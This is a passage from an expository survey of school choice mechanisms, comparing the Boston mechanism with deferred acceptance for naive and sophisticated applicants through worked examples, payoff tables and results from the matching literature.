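| j | y | z |
| k | z | x |

When i becomes sophisticated, she moves from her third choice to her second. As a result, j falls from first choice to second, and k rises from last choice to third, even though k has learned nothing and submits the same list as before.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues state a stronger proposition for markets where all students rank the schools in the same order. Still assuming strict priorities and complete information, they claim that when one naive student becomes sophisticated, no other student, naive or sophisticated, does better. If she strictly gains, somebody else strictly loses.

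The problem is simpler when all students rank the schools the same way. The best school takes the students with the highest priority there, the next school takes the remaining students with the highest priority there, and so on, so there is only one stable matching. There is then only one equilibrium outcome too, and the result does not depend on assuming that students reach the best equilibrium. A student can also gain strictly only if another loses, because they all want the same schools.

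However, the claim about the other naive students is false, as a small change to the example shows. Let all four students rank the schools a, y, x, z, and let j have priority over i at y. If everyone is naive, h gets a in round 1, j gets y in round 2, i gets x in round 3 and k is left with z. If i becomes sophisticated, she lists y first and gets it in round 1, while the others apply to a. Students j and k then find y full and both apply to x in round 3, where k has priority and gets the seat, so j goes to z. The assignments are the same as in the table above, and k again rises from z to x.

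The error in the published proof is the inference that every student along the chain of displacements from school to school moves down. Both outcomes are efficient, so somebody must move down when i moves up, but in this example j moves down two places and k moves up one. The rest of the proposition holds. The newly sophisticated student does at least as well as before, the other sophisticated students do no better, and her gain always makes somebody worse off. The full claim is also true if every school uses the same priority order, because she then moves up a single queue and nobody else can advance.

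The example shows that naive students can benefit from the strategising of others even with strict priorities and complete information, contrary to what Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues concluded from their proposition. When i goes after y, she stops competing for x, and the student next in line for x gets the seat.

### Naive applicants compared with deferred acceptance

For a given student, S is at least as large as D (Proposition 3) and at least as large as N (Proposition 4). Neither proposition compares N with D, and Babaioff and colleagues note that either can be larger. A naive student may lose from the Boston mechanism, as i3 does when i2 takes her seat at b, or gain from it, as i3 does in the first example of the opening section.

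That second case involved only naive students, but a naive student can also gain when some of the others are sophisticated. In the version of the four-school example where everyone ranks the schools alike, deferred acceptance gives y to j, x to i and z to k. When i is sophisticated, the Boston mechanism gives k her third choice instead of her last, while j, who is also naive, falls from her second choice to her last. In the version where j prefers y, deferred acceptance gives y to i, z to j and x to k. The Boston mechanism produces the same assignment when i is sophisticated, so by strategising i only gets the school that her priority would have given her under deferred acceptance.

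The propositions do not establish how large any of these differences are. "At least as well" includes getting the same school under both mechanisms, so a district could have many sophisticated families without any of them gaining. The propositions also compare schools only by rank, so a fall from first choice to second counts the same whether the family hardly cares or has to send its child across the city. They do not imply that sophisticated students end up with better schools than naive ones. In the four-school example, h is the only student who gets her favourite when i strategises, and she is naive but lives in the right place or has a sibling at the right school.

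### When families can choose their district

Both propositions assume that the same students apply whichever mechanism the district uses. Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang (2024), in *Multi-District School Choice*, dropped this assumption. Some families can move to a neighbouring district, and others use a false address. The paper cites a 2005 report to the Berkeley, California, school district, which estimated that 7.8 to 12 percent of its high school students lived outside the district. In the paper's model, each student applies in only one district, and some students can choose which. Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang proved that a sophisticated student may then prefer deferred acceptance, and may benefit when a naive student becomes sophisticated.

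Their example for deferred acceptance has one district with schools a and b and another with school c, each with one seat.

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| i1 prefers (naive) | a | b |
| i2 prefers (sophisticated) | b | a |
| i3 prefers (sophisticated, may choose either district) | b | c |

At school a, i2 has priority over i1. At school b, the priority order is i1, i3, i2. Under the Boston mechanism, i3 applies in the first district and lists b first. i1 has listed a first, so she does not compete with i3 for b in the first round, and i3 has priority over i2 there. Knowing this, i2 lists a first and gets it, and i1 gets no school.

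Under deferred acceptance, i3 would end up with no school if she applied in the district with a and b. She would push i2 out of b, i2 would push i1 out of a, and i1 would then apply to b and push out i3. She therefore applies to c in the other district, which leaves b for i2 and a for i1. The sophisticated i2 gets her first choice instead of the second choice she gets under the Boston mechanism, and the naive i1 gets her first choice instead of no school. Lemma 1 does not apply, because it compares two sets of priorities for the same applicants, and here the change of mechanism leads i3 to leave.

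The other reversal occurs in an example from Gonczarowski and colleagues, in which one district uses deferred acceptance and its neighbour uses the Boston mechanism. A naive student takes her fourth choice in the first district because a truthful list in the second would get her nothing. If she becomes sophisticated, she can get her third choice in the second district by listing it first. Her old seat then goes to a sophisticated student who had wanted it.

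They also examined large markets with random preferences and priorities. The expected number of sophisticated students who would benefit if a particular naive student became sophisticated grows at least in proportion to the size of the market. But the share the proof guarantees is less than one student in a billion billion, because they did not try to find a realistic figure. For sophisticated students who prefer deferred acceptance, they proved only that the expected number does not shrink to zero as the market grows, and they acknowledged that such students may be rare.

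## Naive applicants can benefit when others strategise

In Pathak and Sönmez's model, sophisticated applicants do well because they know exactly whom they are competing against. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues objected that real families rarely know this much. If a district sorts applicants into a few large priority classes and draws the lottery after families submit their lists, a family cannot know its own place in a school's priority order, let alone anyone else's.

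Such a family can still strategise, but only by judging its odds. If it doesn't rank the most popular school first because its chances seem too low, it may give up a seat it would have won in the lottery. That seat goes to a family that did rank the school first, perhaps a naive one.

### Why strength of preference matters

The argument starts from a district with no naive students. Three sophisticated students apply to three schools with one seat each. The schools have no priorities, so a lottery settles every tie. All three students prefer a to b and b to c, but the strength of their preferences differs.

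| Value of a seat at | Students 1 and 2 | Student 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

Every assignment here is stable, because no school puts one student ahead of another. Every assignment is also Pareto efficient, because one student can get a better place only if another gets a worse one. The usual standards of stability and Pareto efficiency therefore don't help distinguish good assignments from bad ones.

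Deferred acceptance gives each student a one-third chance of each school, for an expected utility of 1/3. Under the Boston mechanism, students 1 and 2 do best to list a first whatever the others do, because they value b so little. If student 3 also listed a first, her expected utility would be 1/3. If she lists b first, she is certain to get it, and her utility is 0.4. Students 1 and 2 then each have an even chance of a, so their expected utility is also 0.4.

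All three do better, although there are no extra seats, because they have in effect traded chances. Student 3 gives up a one-third chance of a and gets rid of a one-third chance of c. Students 1 and 2 lose their chance of b, which they hardly wanted, and each now gets a or c with equal probability.

Deferred acceptance cannot produce this trade because it uses only the order of the schools on each list. Two students with the same order and the same priorities get the same chances, no matter how much more one of them cares. Under the Boston mechanism, a student who ranks school a first may lose her chance at school b, so her first choice partly reveals how much she wants each school. Some Boston parents saw it this way, and one complained at a School Committee hearing in 2004 that the proposed change "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize".

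An assignment of chances is ex ante Pareto efficient if no reallocation of the chances before the lottery could make one student better off without making another worse off. In the example, deferred acceptance is not ex ante efficient. This is hard to avoid. As Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues point out, Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that a mechanism that treats students symmetrically cannot in general be both strategy-proof and ex ante efficient. On this view, deferred acceptance gives up some efficiency so that families can safely rank schools honestly.

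Antonio Miralles (2009) independently made a similar argument in a paper subtitled *The Case for the Boston Mechanism*. He assumed that all students are in the same priority class, and found that the Boston mechanism beats deferred acceptance on several ex ante measures of efficiency. Deferred acceptance does especially badly in his model when all students rank the schools alike, since it then amounts to an equal lottery over the seats.

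### Six students, three of them naive

To bring in naive students, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues doubled the example. Each school now has two seats, and each type has two students, one naive and one sophisticated. Types 1, 2 and 3 value the schools as students 1, 2 and 3 did.

Under deferred acceptance, each of the six students has a one-third chance of each school, so everyone's expected utility is again 1/3. Under the Boston mechanism, the three naive students and the sophisticated students of types 1 and 2 list the schools truthfully, while the sophisticated type 3 student lists b first. The five truthful students compete for the two seats at a, so each has a 2/5 chance of getting one. The three who miss out apply to b, which has one seat left, so each of the five has a 1/5 chance of b and a 2/5 chance of c.

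| Student | Chance of a, b, c | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types 1 and 2, naive or sophisticated | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Type 3, naive | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Type 3, sophisticated | 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

(The 2009 working paper prints the last student's payoff as 2. Since she is certain of a school she values at 0.4, this must be a misprint.)

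Two of the three naive students are better off than under deferred acceptance because the strategist avoided a. The naive type 3 student is slightly worse off, because her chance of b falls by more than her chance of a rises, and she values b more than the other two do. Every student who lists truthfully is more likely to get a, the best school, than under deferred acceptance, but also more likely to get c, the worst, while the chance of b falls from 1/3 to 1/5. If c is worth nothing, this change helps a student who values a more than twice as much as b and hurts one who values it less than twice as much.

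The effect grows with the number of strategists. If the naive type 3 student also becomes sophisticated, both type 3 students take b, and the other four compete for two seats at a. All six then have an expected utility of 0.4. The sophisticated students of types 1 and 2 rise from 0.36 to 0.4 because another student has become sophisticated. Pathak and Sönmez's Proposition 4 rules out such a gain when priorities are strict. The strategist who already had b stays at 0.4. So no strategist in this market has a reason to withhold advice, unlike the strategists in Pathak and Sönmez's model.

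No naive student in the example does better than a sophisticated one with the same values, which is consistent with the other half of Proposition 4, that a student does at least as well when she is sophisticated. For a type 3 student, N is 0.32, S is 0.40 and D is 0.33, so her absolute gain as a naive student, N − D, is about −0.01, and her relative gain from sophistication, S − N, is 0.08. Students of types 1 and 2 have no relative gain, because their best list is the true one, and their absolute gain is about 0.03 whether they are naive or sophisticated. The claim that the Boston mechanism can be good for naive students is about the absolute gain, N − D.

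### The general result for strategists

The paper's first two theorems cover markets of any size in which all students rank the schools in the same order and no school has priorities. Each student draws her values for the schools from a common probability distribution. She knows the distribution and her own values, but not the other students' values. This is much more plausible than the earlier assumption that everyone knows everything. A strategy now specifies the list a student submits for each set of values she might have, and an equilibrium is symmetric if students with the same values behave the same way.

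Theorem 1 assumes that all students are sophisticated. In any symmetric equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, every student, whatever her values, does at least as well as under deferred acceptance.

The proof considers what a student could achieve by imitating the others. Under deferred acceptance everyone submits the same list, so a school that fills its q seats admits each of the n students with probability q/n. The same seats fill under the Boston mechanism, so a student's chance of getting into that school, averaged over all the values she might have drawn, is also q/n.

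Now suppose a student ignores her own values, draws a set of values at random from the distribution, and submits the list that a student with those values would submit. Her chance at each school is then the average, q/n, the same as under deferred acceptance. She could always submit this list, so in equilibrium she does at least as well as under deferred acceptance, and better if her values give her a reason to prefer some other mix of chances.

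The argument holds only if her rivals behave the same way whatever she does. They do, because they cannot see her values and know only the distribution. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues add that a similar result holds with complete information if the numbers of students and seats are very large and the number of schools is fixed, because only the share of families submitting each list then matters.

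### What the theorem promises naive students

For Theorem 2, the authors let each student be naive with the same probability, whatever her values. It has three parts.

1. In any symmetric equilibrium, every sophisticated student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. The imitation argument still works, because a sophisticated student can imitate the naive ones as well by submitting the true list some of the time.

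2. If any sophisticated student departs from the true order with positive probability, naive students have a better chance at the top of the list. More exactly, for some number j, a naive student is at least as likely as under deferred acceptance to get each of the j best schools, and strictly more likely to get one of them.

3. If sophisticated students with certain values list truthfully in equilibrium, then naive students with the same values also do at least as well as under deferred acceptance. The two submit the same list and so have the same chances, and part 1 covers the sophisticated one.

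For part 2, let j be the first position at which some strategist departs from the true order. Everybody lists the schools above j truthfully, so those schools admit students with the same probabilities as under deferred acceptance. At the j-th school, a naive student who was rejected by the earlier schools ranks ahead of the strategist who listed it lower and ties with everyone else, so her chance of admission there is higher than under deferred acceptance. In the six-student example, j is 1 and the school is a.

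Part 2 does not cover the schools below j, where a naive student can lose. The naive type 3 student has a better chance of admission to school a, as the theorem guarantees, but is still worse off. Only part 3 guarantees anything about a naive student's overall expected utility, and it applies only to those who happen to list schools as a strategist would.

The gain also depends on students differing in how strongly they feel. Suppose that all of them put exactly the same values on the schools, and that a student is naive with probability x. Both mechanisms fill the same seats, so the average expected utility is the same under both:

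x · N + (1 − x) · S = D.

By part 1, S is at least D, so N is at most D. If all students want school a equally, any gain to the strategists is a loss to the naive students. The case that the Boston mechanism helps naive families is therefore strongest where some families badly want the top school and others like the second almost as much.

### If families disagree about which school is best

The assumption that all students rank the schools alike simplifies a real pattern. In 2007–08, two years after Boston adopted deferred acceptance, 8 of the 26 schools that took ninth graders were overdemanded. When Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues instead drew each student's first choice at random, about 22 schools were overdemanded on average. Boston families evidently wanted many of the same schools. But their rankings also differed, since only one school could have been overdemanded if they had all ranked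 the schools identically.

Akyol, Hafalir and Miralles (2023), in *Bayesian School Choice*, examined what happens in between. Their smallest interesting case has three sophisticated students, two schools with one seat each, and no priorities. Each student prefers school a with probability p and school b otherwise.

When p is 1/2, the Boston mechanism is better for every student whatever her values. Truthful listing is an equilibrium, and each student gets her favourite with probability 7/12, compared with 1/2 under deferred acceptance, because a student who loses the lottery at a cannot push out somebody who listed b first. When p is 1, the students all agree and the 2011 theorem applies. But for every p strictly between 1/2 and 1, a student with some possible values does better under deferred acceptance. The students who do worse under the Boston mechanism are those for whom listing a first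 and listing b first are about equally good. Akyol and colleagues call the earlier findings "knife-edge" results.

They even found markets with nearly complete agreement in which every student prefers deferred acceptance. In their example p is 0.975.

| Value of a and b | Share of students | First on her Boston list | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.8749 | 60% | a | 0.6250 | 0.6260 |
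| 1 and 0.8751 | 37.5% | b | 0.6251 | 0.6261 |
| 0 and 1 | 2.5% | b | 0.6533 | 0.6583 |

The first two groups have practically the same values, so there is almost no difference in strength of preference for the Boston mechanism to exploit. But the mechanism does cause losses, because many students who prefer school a list school b first, since it looks safer, and compete there with the few students who value only b. The losses are all below 1 percent, and the example depends on deferred acceptance using a single lottery for both schools. Akyol and colleagues proved that if each school draws its own lottery, deferred acceptance can never be better for every student in this setting.

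Their main theorem is more favourable to the Boston mechanism. If a student's value for one school is independent of her value for the other, the average student does better under the Boston mechanism, whatever the distributions of those values. So the average student still benefits when families disagree about the schools, though the guarantee to each student no longer holds. The proof covers only this small market, but in simulations Miralles had reported, his similar results carried over to more realistic cases.

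When students' preferences are unrelated to one another, the two mechanisms can be compared by rank alone. Ortega (2026), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Immediate and Deferred Acceptance*, assumed that everyone lists truthfully, which makes all students naive in effect. In his simulations with 10,000 students and as many single-seat schools, students got on average their 8.4th choice under the Boston mechanism and their 9.7th under deferred acceptance. Naive students therefore gain some advantage without any strategists to help them. He also proved that the ratio between the two averages tends to one as the market grows, so in large markets the gain is small relative to the average rank. This gain differs from the one in the 2011 paper, because the average rank cannot change when all students rank the schools alike. In the six-student example, it is 2 under both mechanisms.

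### If some students have priority

Most districts do give some children priority, and the guarantee then fails even for sophisticated applicants. In *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare*, Troyan (2012) changed one detail of the three-student market by giving student 1 priority at school b, perhaps because she lives nearby. A lottery breaks all other ties. All three students are sophisticated and prefer a to b and b to c, and each school has one seat. Everyone values a seat at a at 1 and a seat at c at 0. Each student has a 10 percent chance of valuing b at more than 0.80, and otherwise values it at less than 0.51.

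In the equilibrium Troyan describes, students who value b highly list it first and the others list a first. Suppose a high value is 0.9. Student 1 is then certain to get b if she lists it first. Under deferred acceptance she could try for a, with a one-third chance of getting it, and fall back on b with her priority intact.

| A student who values b at 0.9 | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
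|---|---|---|
| Student 1, with priority at b | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Student 2 or 3, without priority | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Student 1 plays a best response and still does worse than she would under deferred acceptance. Under the Boston mechanism she can use her priority at b only by giving up her chance of a. With strict priorities known in advance, she would not have to make this choice, because she would know whether she could get into a. The students without priority gain a great deal, which matches the 2011 paper's finding that the Boston mechanism tends to give children who live elsewhere access to good schools.

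Troyan generalised the example by showing that if some student is guaranteed a seat at one school by listing it first, but not at another, then there are distributions of values for which some students strictly prefer deferred acceptance to any equilibrium of the Boston mechanism. Walk zones often meet this condition. Because he chose the values to produce the result, it shows that such students can exist but not how common they are.

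He also recovered a version of the original theorem by having students compare the mechanisms before they know their values or their priorities, as if they did not yet know where they would live. If they will all rank the schools alike, each expects to do at least as well in any symmetric equilibrium of the Boston mechanism as under any strategy-proof mechanism that treats students with the same lists and priorities equally. The proof again uses imitation, with each student copying the average behaviour of those who share her priorities.

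Troyan suggests that this is the right view for a school district, which sets rules for years ahead and for future families. It is less reassuring to a family that already lives next door to a good school. Priorities tied to an address or a sibling last for years, so the same families can lose each time, even if the average over all families rises.

### If strategists do not reach a symmetric equilibrium

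Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues defend the restriction to symmetric equilibria because there is usually no known pattern that would lead families with the same values to behave differently. A parents' group that coordinates its members' lists could create such a pattern. Suppose all six students in the earlier example are sophisticated and of type 3, and two of them list b first. These lists form an equilibrium in which those two get 0.4 each, but the other four do worse than under deferred acceptance. The four compete for two seats at a and end up at c if they lose, so each has an expected utility of 0.3 rather than 1/3. If one of them switched to b, she would be the third applicant for two seats there, and her expected utility would fall to about 0.27.

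Students may find it difficult to reach any equilibrium of this kind. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) found in *Boston versus Deferred Acceptance in an Interim Setting* that laboratory subjects failed to reach equilibria that require untruthful lists, even in simple settings with plenty of feedback and repetition. The gains in Theorems 1 and 2 depend on students listing untruthfully in exactly the right cases. If the type 3 strategist in the six-student example fails to see that she should list b first, everyone is back at 1/3.

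### Why the sophisticated still come out ahead

In the 2011 model, nobody can tell who is naive. If a sophisticated student submits her true list, she has exactly the same chances as a naive student with the same values, because her rivals don't know her type and can't react to it. She departs from the true list only when that serves her at least as well, so her prospects are never worse than the naive student's, however much naive students benefit from her presence. Babaioff and colleagues point out that this follows from the assumption that sophistication is random and unobserved. It need not hold when strategists know which students will list truthfully and can plan around them.

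## Being known to be naive can be an advantage

Strategists who know that a rival is naive know that she will list her favourite school first whatever they do, so some of them do better by listing another school first. This raises her chance at her favourite school. Babaioff and colleagues used this idea to show that her relative gain from sophistication, S − N, can be negative when a lottery decides between applicants. When priorities are strict, it can't be negative in the best equilibrium.

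The advantage comes from commitment. A sophisticated student can also list her favourite school first, but her rivals know she would change her list if that helped her, so they have less reason to avoid that school. Babaioff and colleagues compare the naive student to a Stackelberg leader, a player who commits to a move before the others choose theirs. She has not chosen to commit, but her rivals are in the same position as if she had.

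In the model, all students are in the same priority class at every school, and the district draws the lottery after students submit their lists. Students know one another's preferences and know who is naive.

### Three students and two seats

Schools a and b have one seat each. Three students each value a at 3, b at 2 and being unassigned at 0. A student's expected utility depends on which school she lists first and on how many of the other two students list school a first.

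| Other students who list a first | She lists a first | She lists b first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5/3 |
| One | 3/2 | 1 |
| Both | 5/3 | 2 |

If all three list the same school first, each has a one-third chance of each seat, for an expected payoff of 5/3. If two list one school first and the third lists the other, the third student is certain of her seat. The other two each have an even chance of getting theirs, and the loser gets nothing because both seats are gone.

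Suppose that all three are sophisticated and that each lists a first with probability p. Listing a first is then worth

3(1 − p)² + (3/2) · 2p(1 − p) + (5/3)p² = 3 − 3p + (5/3)p²,

and listing b first is worth

(5/3)(1 − p)² + 1 · 2p(1 − p) + 2p² = 5/3 − (4/3)p + (5/3)p².

A student randomizes between the two lists only if they have the same expected value to her. This happens when p is 0.8, which gives the only symmetric equilibrium. Both seats always fill and are worth 5 in total, so each of the three students has an expected payoff of 5/3.

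Now suppose i1 is naive and the other two know it. Each of them lists a first with some probability q. For i2, listing a first is worth (3/2)(1 − q) + (5/3)q, and listing b first is worth (1 − q) + 2q. These are equal when q is 0.6.

| | i1 is sophisticated | i1 is naive |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that i2 lists a first (the same for i3) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Expected utility of i1 | 5/3 | 9/5 |
| Expected utility of i2 and of i3 | 5/3 | 8/5 |

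i1 gains only because i2 and i3 respond to knowing that she is naive. If they had kept listing a first with probability 0.8, her expected payoff from a truthful list would have been 5/3, as before. Because they lower that probability to 0.6, her chance of having no rival at a rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Under deferred acceptance, all three would submit the same list and each would have an expected payoff of 5/3. So in this example the naive student is better off under the Boston mechanism, and the two sophisticated students are worse off.

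The example depends on i2 and i3 behaving alike. There are also equilibria in which two students list a first and the third lists b first. The third student is certain of a seat worth 2, and the other two expect 3/2 each. A naive i1 always lists a first, while a sophisticated i1 might be the one who lists b first. In these equilibria, her naivety therefore never helps her and may lower her expected payoff by 1/2.

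### An example that does not depend on symmetry

Babaioff and colleagues therefore add a second example, with five students and six one-seat schools. Every student values her first choice at 4, her second at 3 and any other school at 0.

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| i1 prefers | a | b |
| i2 prefers | a | c |
| i3 prefers | a | d |
| i4 prefers | b | e |
| i5 prefers | c | f |

Nobody but i3 wants d, so she can try for a and still fall back on d. Students i4 and i5 can likewise fall back on e and f. These three therefore list truthfully whether or not they are naive, and only i1 and i2 have a decision to make. If both list a first, three students compete for it and each has a one-third chance, worth 4/3. i1 and i2 cannot then fall back on their second choices, which i4 and i5 have already taken. If i1 lists b first instead, she competes only with i4 and has a one-half chance, worth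 3/2. The payoffs to i1 and i2 are as follows.

| | i2 lists a first | i2 lists c first |
|---|---|---|
| i1 lists a first | 4/3, 4/3 | 2, 3/2 |
| i1 lists b first | 3/2, 2 | 3/2, 3/2 |

Each of the two students wants to list a first only if the other doesn't. In two equilibria, one lists a first and the other doesn't. In a third, each lists a first with probability 3/4 and expects 3/2. In all three, at least one student expects only 3/2, and she would be better off if the others knew she was naive. Her rival would then expect 4/3 from listing a first and 3/2 from not doing so, so the rival would not list a first and the naive student would expect 2.

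The example also shows that a naive student can fare differently in different equilibria, which Pathak and Sönmez's Proposition 2 rules out for strict priorities. Suppose i4 is naive. If i2 gives way, i4 has b to herself and gets a payoff of 4. If i1 gives way, i4 must compete with i1 for b and her expected payoff is 3.5. Neither equilibrium is better for everyone, so selecting the best one does not remove the problem.

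With strict priorities, commitment of this kind has no value. Only rivals with higher priority can take a student's seat, and they will get in if they apply, whether or not she does, so her commitment gives them no reason to apply elsewhere. In a lottery, each additional applicant lowers everyone's odds, so her commitment may deter a rival who might have won.

### Large random markets

Examples this small could be curiosities. Theorem 3.1 addresses that worry for a market with n students and n schools, each with one seat. Each student wants two schools, drawn at random, and values them at u1 and u2. Each student is naive with probability p, independently of the others, where p is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem requires that

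u1 > u2 > (2/3)u1 > 0.

Under the last condition, a one-half chance of the second choice, worth u2/2, is better than a one-third chance of the first, worth u1/3. If the second choice were worth much less, everybody would list truthfully and there would be nobody to deter.

Under these conditions there is a constant τ > 0, which does not depend on n, such that in every large enough market:

- an expected number of at least τn naive students would do strictly better as sophisticated ones, and
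- in any equilibrium, an expected number of at least τn sophisticated students would do strictly better as naive ones.

The proof relies on finding small groups of students whose schools nobody else wants. For the sophisticated students who would rather be naive, it uses copies of the five-student example. For the naive students who would rather be sophisticated, it uses a group in which naivety deters nobody. This group consists of i1 to i4 from that example, except that i2's second choice is as safe as i3's, so both try for a whatever i1 does. If i1 is truthful, she gets a one-third chance of a, worth 4/3, but she could have had an even chance of b, worth 3/2. Her rivals in the two groups differ only in what they lose if they miss their first choice.

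The theorem does not show that either case is common. Isolated groups of exactly the right shape are rare, and the proof's lower bound on the share of students who would rather be naive is below one in a million. The lower bound for those who would rather be sophisticated is about one in 90,000, even when nearly everybody is naive. Other patterns of competition must make the true shares larger, but the paper does not estimate them.

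The advantage also depends on the structure of the market. When there are as many schools as students, each school has only a handful of applicants, so one applicant can noticeably change the odds for the rest. In a district with a few large schools, one child's commitment would change those odds very little. Babaioff and colleagues say they do not study markets with a fixed number of schools and a very large number of students.

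### Groups with a reputation

In practice nobody knows whether a particular child's parents strategise. Other families may have an idea of how people from her neighbourhood or social background tend to behave, and Babaioff and colleagues interpret their result as being about such groups. They grant that an individual is always at least as well off being sophisticated if others' beliefs about her stay the same. A group can still do better if its members are naive and outsiders know it.

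Theorem B.1 covers this case. Everyone knows which group each student belongs to and what share of each group is naive, but only the student herself knows her own type. The theorem requires the naive share of every group to be below

t* = 3(u1 − u2)/u1.

With values of 4 and 3, t* is 3/4. In large markets, a constant share of students would then again be better off if their whole group were sophisticated and everybody knew it, and a constant share would be better off if their whole group were naive and everybody knew it.

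The five-student example shows where the threshold comes from. Let i1 and i2 belong to different groups, and suppose everyone in i1's group is naive. If i2 is sophisticated she gives way, and i1 expects 2. If i2 is naive she does not, and i1 expects 4/3. When the naive share of i2's group is r, i1 therefore expects

2 − (2/3)r,

which is more than the 3/2 she could get by listing b first only if r is below 3/4. With r at 0.3, for example, she expects 1.8. Commitment is worth less the more of her rivals are committed too, because there are fewer left who will respond.

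A family from a naive community might also benefit because its neighbours, whose children often compete with its own, are easy to predict. The proof excludes this effect because it covers only rivals from different groups, so the gain it establishes comes entirely from how outsiders respond.

### Two strategists in a prisoner's dilemma

The comparison with deferred acceptance also changes. Proposition 4.1 gives a market in which both sophisticated students would prefer deferred acceptance and both naive students would prefer the Boston mechanism. Schools a and b have one seat each, and all four students value a at 4. Students i1 and i2 are naive and do not want b, while i3 and i4 are sophisticated and value b at 3.

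The table gives the payoffs to i3 and i4 under the Boston mechanism.

| | i4 lists a first | i4 lists b first |
|---|---|---|
| i3 lists a first | 5/2, 5/2 | 4/3, 3 |
| i3 lists b first | 3, 4/3 | 3/2, 3/2 |

If both list a first, each has a one-quarter chance of a, which contributes 1 to the expected payoff. Nobody else wants b, so one of them must get it. Each therefore also has an even chance of b, which contributes 3/2, for a total of 5/2. If only i4 switches to b, she is certain to get it, while i3 has a one-third chance of a and no chance of b. If both switch, they compete for b and each expects 3/2.

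Listing b first is better for i3 whatever i4 does. It gives i3 3 instead of 5/2 if i4 does not list b first, and 3/2 instead of 4/3 if i4 does. The same holds for i4, so in the only equilibrium both list b first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each gets 3/2 when both could have had 5/2 by not listing b first.

Deferred acceptance avoids this problem because a student who lists school a first keeps her full chance at school b. Students i3 and i4 therefore list truthfully, and each has an expected payoff of 5/2.

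| | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| i1 and i2, naive | 2 | 1 |
| i3 and i4, sophisticated | 3/2 | 5/2 |

The two seats are worth 7 in total under either mechanism. By avoiding a, each strategist in effect transfers one unit of utility to a naive student. The strategists could both keep that unit by agreeing to list a first, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

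This contradicts Pathak and Sönmez's finding for strict priorities that strategists do at least as well in the best equilibrium as under deferred acceptance. Their Proposition 1 fails too. The naive students have a as their first choice and do not want b, so they have no priority to lose, and the augmented economy is the same as the original one. In some of its stable matchings i3 or i4 gets a, but neither ever does under the Boston mechanism, so the equilibrium outcomes are no longer the same as the stable matchings.

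The example also falls outside the lottery result of Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, whose guarantee for sophisticated students holds only when all students rank the schools alike and nobody can tell who is naive. Here the naive students, unlike the others, want only one school, and the sophisticated students know that the naive ones will not change their rankings.

### Losing options and facing less competition

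Theorem 4.2 extends the comparison with deferred acceptance to large random markets of the same kind. It assumes only that u1 > u2 > 0 and holds for any division of the students into naive and sophisticated. In every large enough market, an expected constant share of each type strictly prefers deferred acceptance to any equilibrium of the Boston mechanism, and an expected constant share of each type has the opposite preference. Those preferences would not change if any students changed type.

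Three students are enough to show why. First and second choices are worth 4 and 3 in this version.

| | First | Second | Boston mechanism | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | a | b | 2 | 2.75 |
| i2 | a | c | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| i3 | b | d | 4 | 3.75 |

All three students list truthfully whatever their type. Under the Boston mechanism, i1 has an even chance of a, and if she loses, i3 already has b. Under deferred acceptance, she can still compete with i3 for b, which adds a one-in-four chance of a seat worth 3. That added chance comes at i3's expense, so i3 is better off under the Boston mechanism. The share of students the proof guarantees is again small, about one in 7,500 for each preference.

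Babaioff and colleagues attribute the sophisticated applicant's side of the comparison to two effects. The Boston mechanism in effect lets her compete for only one overdemanded school, so she can't try for another, but she may face less competition at the school she chooses. With strict priorities, losing the option to try for another school doesn't hurt her, because she never needs a second try.

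*Naive and Sophisticated Applicants under the Boston Mechanism* illustrates the benefit with two schools, a and b, that have one seat each and that n students value almost equally. A quarter of the students slightly prefer a, and the rest slightly prefer b. Under deferred acceptance, everyone has about a 1/n chance at each school, worth about 2/n in total. Under the Boston mechanism, if half of the students are sophisticated, enough of them apply to a to equalize the number of applicants at the two schools, and everyone again expects about 2/n. If only a twelfth are sophisticated, at most a third of all students apply to a, so each sophisticated student who applies there expects at least about 3/n. Naive students who prefer a gain just as much, while those who prefer b compete with at least two-thirds of all students and expect at most about 1.5/n.

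A strategist loses under the Boston mechanism if each of her rivals wants only one of the schools she wants, perhaps because they have good alternatives outside the system. She then can't reduce the competition she faces by ranking schools strategically, and the mechanism only takes away her second chance at admission. This happens to i1 in the three-student example.

### When naivety does more harm than good

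Naivety also hurts a student, even when it deters some rivals, because a naive student wastes applications on schools that are already full. In Example 5.1 of the 2020 version, n students all have the same preferences over three schools.

| School | Seats | Value of a seat |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 9 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | n − 3 | 1/(2(n − 3)) |

If all n students are sophisticated, about nine in ten list a first and the others list b first. They all list c second, since a and b will almost certainly be full by then. The seats are worth 10.5 in total, so each student has an expected payoff of 10.5/n.

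A naive i1 lists a, b, c. If she misses a, which she almost certainly does, she applies to b in round 2 and finds it full. All the other rejected applicants apply to c and fill it, so she gets nothing. Her commitment slightly reduces a's appeal to the others, but the effect is tiny because she is one of n applicants. Babaioff and colleagues show that her expected payoff is at most about 10.1/n. She loses roughly the value of her chance at c, which outweighs anything she gains at a.

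### Whether others know and respond

The main objection to the third view is that it assumes a lot about other students. A student benefits from naivety only if her rivals expect her to be naive, have something to lose by competing with her, draw the right conclusion, and change their lists. Avoiding an overcrowded school requires only knowing that it is overcrowded.

*Matching in the Large* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence that people respond better when they have a clearer idea of what others will do. In one experiment, subjects faced robots in a market of 4,000. When subjects could not be sure what the robots would list, they submitted best responses more often in the larger market, probably because their beliefs about the others were more precise. This supports the assumption that strategists respond to crowds, but gives less support to the idea that they respond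 to the reputation of one particular group of families.

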